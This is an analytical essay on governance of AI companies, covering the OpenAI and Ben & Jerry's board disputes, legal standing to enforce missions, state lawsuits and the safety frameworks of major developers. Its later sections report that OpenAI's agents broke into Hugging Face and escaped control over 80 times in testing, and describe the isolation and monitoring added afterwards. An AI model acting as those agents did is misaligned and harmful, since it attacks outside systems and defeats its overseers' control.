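American politicians condemned the decision, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic branding. The board sued Unilever the next month, after the transfer.

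The directors did win concessions through that lawsuit from Unilever, which agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose and later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides then fought over these promises too, and the board sued again in 2024.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Around the same time, Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two company appointees on a board designed to be independent of the company. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

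### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians nobody can remove

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter use Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI to argue against mission guardians who answer only to themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some companies raise money from people who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice for a mission.
2. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, in the way that shares reward managers for raising profits.
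3. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, nobody corrects them when they are wrong.
4. Such guardians may therefore do too much, harming investors and also defeating their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".
5. If a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians, the guardians have a reason to stay within reasonable limits.

Critics of mission guardians usually argue that they will do too little, because the company needs money and its investors want a return. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen. Their contribution is the fourth step, which they think both boards illustrate. Unilever's shares fell, and Zinger can now sell ice cream in the territories indefinitely. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything, Altman stayed, and most of the directors who had tried to restrain him left, followed by leading researchers who shared their concerns.

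The first step explains why they set aside some apparently successful counterexamples. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. But the Hershey trust needs dividends to pay for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them to fund research, so both do better when the company makes money. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has a guardian but no investors who could clash with it. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require its directors to abandon a profitable product, and its investors would then bear much of the cost.

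Fried and Reiter use the fifth step to explain the override clause in Anthropic's trust. They believe OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the risk in place. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the OpenAI Foundation can now remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis soon, partly because other developers have caught up with OpenAI, so holding it back would now do the public less good.

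They do not say that guardians always fail, or claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians in place. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### How much can three cases prove?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with this kind of conflict, and only two of those, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove. When their paper appeared, those two arrangements had run for about 32 years in total, and each had broken down once. If breakdowns happen at random and at a constant rate, that record fits anything from one every four or five years to less than one a century, which is too wide a range to show whether investors should worry.

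Breakdowns are also much easier to see than successes. The public learned of the Waterbury factory only because the board mentioned it in a lawsuit fourteen years later. If overseers at OpenAI or Ben & Jerry's persuaded managers to drop other bad ideas, those cases are missing from the public record.

The boycott's harm to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value in a very short period, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and rising commodity prices were hurting its margins. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned. The Reuters headline they cite refers to a "GSK debacle" (a failed attempt to buy part of a drug company) and to the arrival of an activist investor.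 The boycott probably made Jope's position worse, but it was one of several problems.

The directors' campaign failed, but it is a slight exaggeration to say that it achieved "the opposite" of what they wanted. Zinger was already selling ice cream in the territories and would probably have carried on if they had done nothing. The campaign turned a licence that Ben & Jerry's might one day have refused to renew into permanent rights. That was a real loss for the directors, but they also won promises of money for causes they supported.

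The comparison is even harder at OpenAI. Altman would also have kept his job if the board had not acted against him. The board lost its most independent members and OpenAI lost safety researchers, but those researchers kept working on safety, in Leike's case at a competitor. No one knows whether AI as a whole became more dangerous as a result.

### When an override clause removes the protection

Fried and Reiter expect investors to use an override sparingly. They think a supermajority is unlikely to oppose guardians strongly "when humanity is actually at risk", and that even greedy investors would fear public anger or government intervention. So investors would remove guardians mainly for being unreasonable, and guardians who knew this would behave reasonably.

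In a real dispute, people would disagree about whether humanity was at risk. The guardians would have ambiguous test results, managers would interpret them more reassuringly, and investors would have to decide whom to believe with a great deal of their money at stake.

Suppose a release would raise the value of a company's shares by 30%, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company and kills thousands of people. An investor who cares only about money has a 99% chance of holding shares worth 1.3 times as much and a 1% chance of holding nothing, for an expected gain of almost 29%. That gain would be the same if the disaster killed millions, because shares cannot fall below zero. Many investors would still vote against the release because they would rather not live through a disaster, but a guardian is there for cases in which investors would approve it.

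An override clause is most useful when the guardians are wrong, but it lets people with a financial stake in the answer decide whether they are, and it does the most harm when the guardians are right. Fried and Reiter concede that the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little. That may be a good trade-off for investors, but it looks much worse for people who own no shares and would still suffer from a bad release.

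There is also little experience with such a clause. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for ten or fifteen years.

### Did OpenAI's board fail, or did its design?

The two boards that Fried and Reiter call fully insulated were not very well insulated in practice. Investors had no legal means of removing OpenAI's directors in 2023, yet most of those directors agreed to leave within five days. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lasted longer but were eventually removed through a change of bylaws. Fried and Reiter respond that this change may be illegal, and that everyone treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years while the damage was done. That is a fair response for Ben & Jerry's, but OpenAI's investors got most of the directors out without an override clause, so having one would only have made the process more orderly.

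A rival explanation is that OpenAI's board was well designed but its directors used their powers badly. Altman criticised the way they handled his removal, and WilmerHale's findings support him on this. The directors gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice and offered staff one vague sentence about candour, without examples. They then appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first joined the revolt against the board.

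The testimony from 2026 strengthens this explanation because it shows how much the directors could have said. If Murati and Sutskever had told the staff in 2023 what they later told the court, some of the 700 might not have signed. The board could have put its evidence in writing, made sure Murati would stay, and told Microsoft who would run the company and why. One former director later said the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and the staff needed to hear that, with reasons, on the first afternoon.

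OpenAI's directors had a reason to act in secret. They suspected Altman of misleading people, and he was much closer to the staff and investors than they were. Several weeks of inquiry would have given him time to organise his defence. Better preparation also would not have changed the staff's financial interest in his return or stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs.

Poor execution probably explains why nearly everyone turned against the board so quickly, but not why the staff's opposition decided the outcome. The board's design contributed to the poor execution, because the outside directors depended on the chief executive for information, which made it hard to build a case against him.

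### What can leave with the founder

A board that dismisses a founder keeps the company's name, contracts and legal rights, but its ability to carry out the mission depends on who stays and who keeps funding the company. If 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have had about 9% of the staff left to pursue a more careful policy, while those who moved could have continued the same work for an owner with no charitable mission.

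*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies guarded against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon social aims because their boards fear takeovers and believe they must maximise profit. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by weakening shareholders, but they also gave large financial interests to employees and suppliers whom they could not easily replace. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can put pressure on a board without a vote by withholding their work or computers.

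Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and its job offer made the staff's threat to resign credible. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and achieved nothing, but once Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, each person could expect to keep working with the same colleagues on similar systems. The letter then showed employees how many others were willing to go, and each new signature made staying less attractive. The board could offer nothing to reverse this.

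Control of money and staff also decided the other two disputes, but in the owner's favour. Google did not need DeepMind's founders to agree to anything, because it would have kept the laboratory without them. Unilever could overrule Ben & Jerry's independent board because it controlled the employees, the bank accounts and the means of transferring the brand. The board's directors used a detailed contract, which DeepMind's founders apparently lacked, to get a settlement, but they did not stop the sales.

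If this is right, overseers who want to be able to dismiss a chief executive need, in addition to a clause in the charter, a successor the staff would accept, their own access to the evidence, and a promise from suppliers to keep serving the company after a change of leader. Smaller powers would probably also be easier to use. Few engineers would resign because a board delayed one model by a month, whereas dismissing a popular chief executive forces everyone to choose a side at once.

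Staff can leave more easily now than in 2023 because there are more well-funded competitors to join and investors readily fund new ones. When Hassabis stepped aside in August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google planned to invest.

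## Who can go to court or to the state when a mission is abandoned

Overseers who lose a dispute inside a company, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, may still ask a judge or a state official to enforce the mission. A court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. A person who is alarmed by what a company is doing usually doesn't have standing, however good their argument. Who has it depends on whether the mission belongs to a charity, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a trust.

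### Charities

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, are often too numerous to bring a lawsuit. States therefore leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general, who can ask a court to hold directors to the charity's purpose, recover misused assets or, in serious cases, remove directors. Some states also let a charity's own directors sue, and donors who gave money for a specific purpose can sometimes sue too.

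Everyone else has to petition the attorney general. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). He was not obliged to act on the request.

An attorney general can compel a company to hand over documents without owning any of its shares. But attorneys general have other cases and limited staff, and their states may depend on the companies they supervise. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

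### Public benefit corporations

At a PBC, only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*), the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

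Listing therefore makes a PBC much easier to sue. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97.17, about 20,600 shares are worth $2 million. Without the $2 million rule for listed companies, plaintiffs would need 2% of a company valued at more than $2 trillion, or over $40 billion of stock. OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2%, but the Foundation can replace the directors instead of suing, and Microsoft has little reason to sue for lower profits.

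Shareholders cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own names. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied it only to suits on the company's behalf, but the current text applies it to any action to enforce the balancing requirement. Activists who buy shares after a bad decision will usually be too late to sue, because a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the decision was made.

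Plaintiffs who get this far must show that directors failed a lenient test. Under section 365, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not been disloyal, so the company can excuse that director from paying damages. Section 365 gives the public no claim, so only investors can enforce the public benefit, and they may earn less if they win.

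OpenAI's charter says that only the mission counts on safety issues, so directors have little to balance there. A shareholder with less than 2% could therefore argue that a suit to enforce the charter falls outside section 367, and that the lenient test for balancing decisions does not apply either. A court would have to decide whether that argument works.

### Anthropic's trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. In 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

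The list excludes employees and the public, and those on it are hard to rely on if the trustees neglect safety. Shareholders who like the resulting profits have no reason to complain, and the company would have to act through a board whose majority the trustees elect.

The trustees could go to court if Anthropic refused to seat directors they had elected. Their shares entitle them to certain notices, and the 2023 arrangement also gave them a contractual right to request information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company could withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. They probably could not bring a balancing suit, because their shares are few and carry almost no financial claim, but electing new directors would be quicker anyway.

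### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could hold OpenAI to its original mission. He had given it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring.

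In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the lawsuit continued, but she later let the case go to trial. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already told the court that she was investigating OpenAI's plans, Law360 reported in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk had to show harm after August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for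 unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. He said he had realised only in 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier, given how close he had been to it.

As Musk says, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, though two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. The verdict set no standard for what a charity's directors owe to a mission like OpenAI's, and it would not protect OpenAI from a promptly filed lawsuit over its future actions.

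The case shows why donors are unreliable enforcers. Organisations usually drift from a mission gradually, so a donor who sues early has little evidence to show a jury, and one who waits for more may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general up to ten years to sue to recover charitable property. Donors may also have other motives. Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI, which called his suit an attempt at sabotage.

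Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has a separate appeal there, which concerns alleged theft of trade secrets rather than OpenAI's mission.

### What the attorneys general can do, and have done

Jennings and Bonta reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI broke the conditions of its 2025 restructuring. Some breaches would be easy to prove. If the head of the safety committee joined the company's board, for example, a judge could compare the list of directors with the agreement and order a change. It would be much harder to prove that directors had secretly weighed revenue when they approved a model, because the evidence would be in private messages and the directors' memories.

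OpenAI could also lose control of its models while keeping every promise about who sits on which board. The attorneys general have broader powers for such cases, and they started to use them after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fifteen states other than California and Delaware told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harm, and stop the testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and later issued a subpoena, an order to hand over information. Baker (2026) reported in November that Jennings's department had also served one (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

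California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

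California's two claims are for unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a large part of the community. Bonta could bring both against a company with no charitable mission or nonprofit parent, so he does not have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking or what "benefits all of humanity" requires.

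California is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for either. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. An injunction matters more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying it.

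OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court had ruled on the claims when California filed them.

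The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating too. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

Attorneys general can loosen conditions as well as enforce them. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to the 2025 agreement should its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could agree to those changes without a public vote.

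### A release that the safety staff opposed

Suppose a company's safety researchers warn in writing that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals. The board reads the warning, hears management's reply and approves the release.

| Who might sue | On what ground | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Retaliation, if the company punishes them for objecting | Possible compensation, but no effect on the release |
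| Shareholders of a PBC who meet the threshold | Failure to balance profit and public benefit | The board probably wins |
| Shareholders of Meta or Alphabet | Breach of directors' ordinary duties | The board probably wins |
| An attorney general | Unfair competition or public nuisance; charity law at OpenAI | The best chance of a court order or settlement, but slow |
| Advocacy groups | Unfair competition | Uncertain |
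| People harmed by the model | Negligence or a defective product | Possible damages, if they can prove the model caused the harm |

The researchers' warning would help the directors in a shareholder suit. It shows that the directors knew about the danger and considered it, which is most of what section 365 requires. Shareholders would have a better case if management had hidden the warning or a director had a personal stake in the release. At OpenAI, minutes showing that directors had discussed lost revenue would also help the shareholders.

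Advocacy groups are already using California's unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business over autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending is not just preparation for a lawsuit. The groups do not have to own shares or persuade an attorney general, but they must still prove that the companies broke the law.

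Hardly any of these people could stop the release in time. A judge asked for an emergency order wants evidence that the plaintiff will probably win and will suffer harm that money cannot repair. Researchers' predictions about a model that nobody has yet misused may not be enough. The evidence would be much stronger after a disaster, but the lawsuit would then be about compensation.

### What a stock-market listing adds

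Investors in a listed company can also sue under federal securities law if they lose money because of the company's false or misleading statement about something important. They do not need to own 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock. In most cases they must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The company can be liable for errors in a prospectus without that proof, so the documents from Anthropic's November share sale are especially important.

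Suppose Anthropic had told investors that it never releases a model while its safety staff have unresolved objections. If it then overruled those staff and its share price fell when the news came out, investors could have a strong claim. Their claim would be much weaker if the company had only promised to take safety seriously, because courts tend to treat such vague language as advertising. Saying nothing can be even safer for the company, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an omission violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes another statement misleading.

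Disclosure law gives companies a reason to describe their safety procedures accurately, but also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the descriptions vague. It does not require the procedures to be good. If a company warned investors that its board might release models over the objections of its safety staff, the board could do so without misleading investors.

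## Who signs off inside the company before the board is asked

A court order usually comes too late to stop a release, so safety decisions depend mainly on a few people inside the company. Under the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers, executives normally make the decision, and directors get involved only if they choose to or someone brings them a problem.

### How a test result becomes a recommendation at OpenAI

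OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have a dangerous capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who advise on risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study by outside evaluators.

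The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

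When an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, what would prevent that and how much risk would remain. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The chief executive can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one, so the group has more influence over whether the question of safeguards comes up than over the final decision. The group approves the descriptions of possible harm behind each threshold, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chair makes any final decisions for the group.

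If the group wrongly places a model below High, the chief executive may never have to explicitly accept a risk. The board would probably find this mistake harder to spot than a decision to overrule the group, because there would be no disagreement to notice.

### The same finding at five developers

The table shows how each company's framework handles a dangerous capability. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI draw on frameworks published in 2025, which those companies can revise at any time.

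| Developer | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | The board's part | Who can amend the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | May review and reverse | Chief executive or a designee, after the group's advice; the board may reverse |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare risk reports | Internal reviewers, and outside reviewers for some reports | Senior officers | Must approve, with the trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | The board, after consulting the trust (rule before the 2026 rewrite) |
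| Google DeepMind | Testing staff | Safety specialists | Internal councils, which approve a response plan | General oversight of risk at Alphabet | Management |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A "leadership team" | Oversight of product compliance | Management |
| xAI | Staff, with a "risk owner" for each main danger | No separate advisory body | Management, under Elon Musk | SpaceX is still setting up its AI division's controls | Management |

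Anthropic gives its directors the firmest role of the five, but only in one situation. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required risk reports to cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger Anthropic's own model adds to what already exists. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

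Suppose a competitor already sells a model that can plan an attack on a hospital's computers. Anthropic could argue that releasing a similar model adds little danger, because an attacker could use the competitor's. That may be true, but if five developers each made the same argument, the hospital would face five such models. It makes sense for people who do not run the business to review this argument.

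OpenAI has a similar exception, but the chief executive can approve its use through the usual process, without the board's approval. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

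Google DeepMind's councils spread responsibility among several executives. That would make it harder for one enthusiast to push a model through, but also harder for outsiders to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. Meta's framework at least specifies that the company will not release a model that reaches its "high" risk level until it has reduced the risk, and will stop developing one that reaches "critical".

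### Founders in the chain

At OpenAI, Sam Altman, one of the founders, makes the final decisions or chooses who makes them. At Anthropic, founders have held both of the most important posts. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carried it out. Sam McCandlish held that post until 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over, according to AI Productivity. Both are founders. Under the old version, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

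A founder may be a stronger safety officer than an employee. Members of OpenAI's advisory group need the leadership's goodwill to keep their positions, but McCandlish and Kaplan each have the same vote in Founder LLC as Amodei. Either could oppose Amodei over a release without losing his own influence over the company.

But a founder has much the same reasons as the chief executive to approve a release. The seven founders' stakes averaged more than $20 billion at the offer price. An outsider in the job would probably have less power but be more likely to judge a release differently.

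As leader of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council in 2025, co-founder Shane Legg had a say in some of the laboratory's most important safety decisions. However, Google gave the council its authority and can change or dissolve it. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can use their votes to overrule whoever signs off on a model, so they do not need a position in any safety framework.

### Rules that executives can rewrite

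A framework restrains a company's executives only until they change it. Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill. When a model passes, the developer can stop training it, or decide that the test was badly designed and write another. The decision may be honest, since many tests are badly designed, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is.

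OpenAI uses the same chain of authority to change its Preparedness Framework as it does to apply it to models. The rules are somewhat stricter for changing its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. Several senior staff can propose changes, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and the company must publish material changes with its reasons within 30 days. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but it has much less power over one that rewrites the framework first.

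The Preparedness Framework and the policy OpenAI wrote for regulators describe the highest level of cyber danger in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore drop this requirement without changing the policy for regulators.

Anthropic's public log (2026) lists eight versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026, four of them in the last three months of that period. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust a say over outside reviews of risk reports.

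Other changes loosened Anthropic's safety policy. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security standard guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 was the set of safeguards required for its more dangerous models. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

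Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and without the log outsiders would know much less about how its rules have changed. But the log also shows why a promise about future models is less reliable than it seems, because the company can find that a requirement is impractical just as it is about to become burdensome.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The most important change made a pause in training more of a last resort. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under later versions of the policy, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would first try to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means.

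Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but every developer already has that freedom. The pledge was valuable because staff, customers and competitors knew from it that Anthropic would have to pause in some circumstances.

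Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it loses revenue, researchers and influence over regulation, and less careful developers end up with the most advanced models. Even if Anthropic kept a promise to pause alone, the world could end up less safe.

The company also had trouble measuring the capabilities that triggered its rules. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

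Critics saw Anthropic as giving up its most important promise as soon as keeping it might require a sacrifice. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic dropped the pledge when it could no longer easily show that its models were below the thresholds. Difficulty in measuring a danger is a poor reason to remove the consequence of failing a test, though it is a good reason to replace the test.

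The argument from competition is better, but it creates a very wide exception. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and leads in AI are short. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, then had the best model again with Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, Anthropic's freedom to pause without falling behind can come and go within a few months, regardless of how dangerous its models are.

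Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. One of its most important safety thresholds concerns this capability. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model reaches the threshold if it doubles the pace of AI progress as a whole, not if it only doubles researchers' productivity. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power, so Anthropic chose the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to reach.

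It is also unclear how much independent scrutiny the rewrite received. Under the earlier rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February, the trust could give its opinion, but its directors could not block the change on their own because they did not become a majority of the board until April.

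Anthropic's honesty still has some merit. If its leaders already knew that they would not pause while competitors continued, keeping the pledge would have misled everyone who relied on it. Anthropic can also use the new reports to say publicly that the industry as a whole is taking unacceptable risks, even when Anthropic itself decides to proceed. But disclosing the risks may not do much to reassure people who think they are unacceptable.

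### OpenAI's halt rule meets a Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to interpret its written rule about stopping. On 7 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that the model was Critical.

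Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it stopped being able to rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

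OpenAI therefore had to write the missing standard while the model was in development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, more barriers between the company's research systems and the internet, and closer monitoring. Some work on Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of other tasks stayed on hold.

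On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had finished and published the new standard. OpenAI could answer that the new security requirements were the standard, so any work that met them was allowed. The framework does not settle this, because it sets no minimum length for a halt and does not require anyone outside the company to approve the standard. The executives who had to follow the rule could also decide when they had met it.

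The halt did have practical effects, however. OpenAI wrote that its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the rule, because OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company might have taken most of the same steps without any framework.

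Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

### Who made the decisions of 2026?

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

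Several executives spoke publicly about these decisions. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the new safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until teams meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

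Neither these statements nor OpenAI's own post of 18 August identifies who ordered the pause. Altman's "we" could mean that he made the decision himself, delegated it or merely accepted it.

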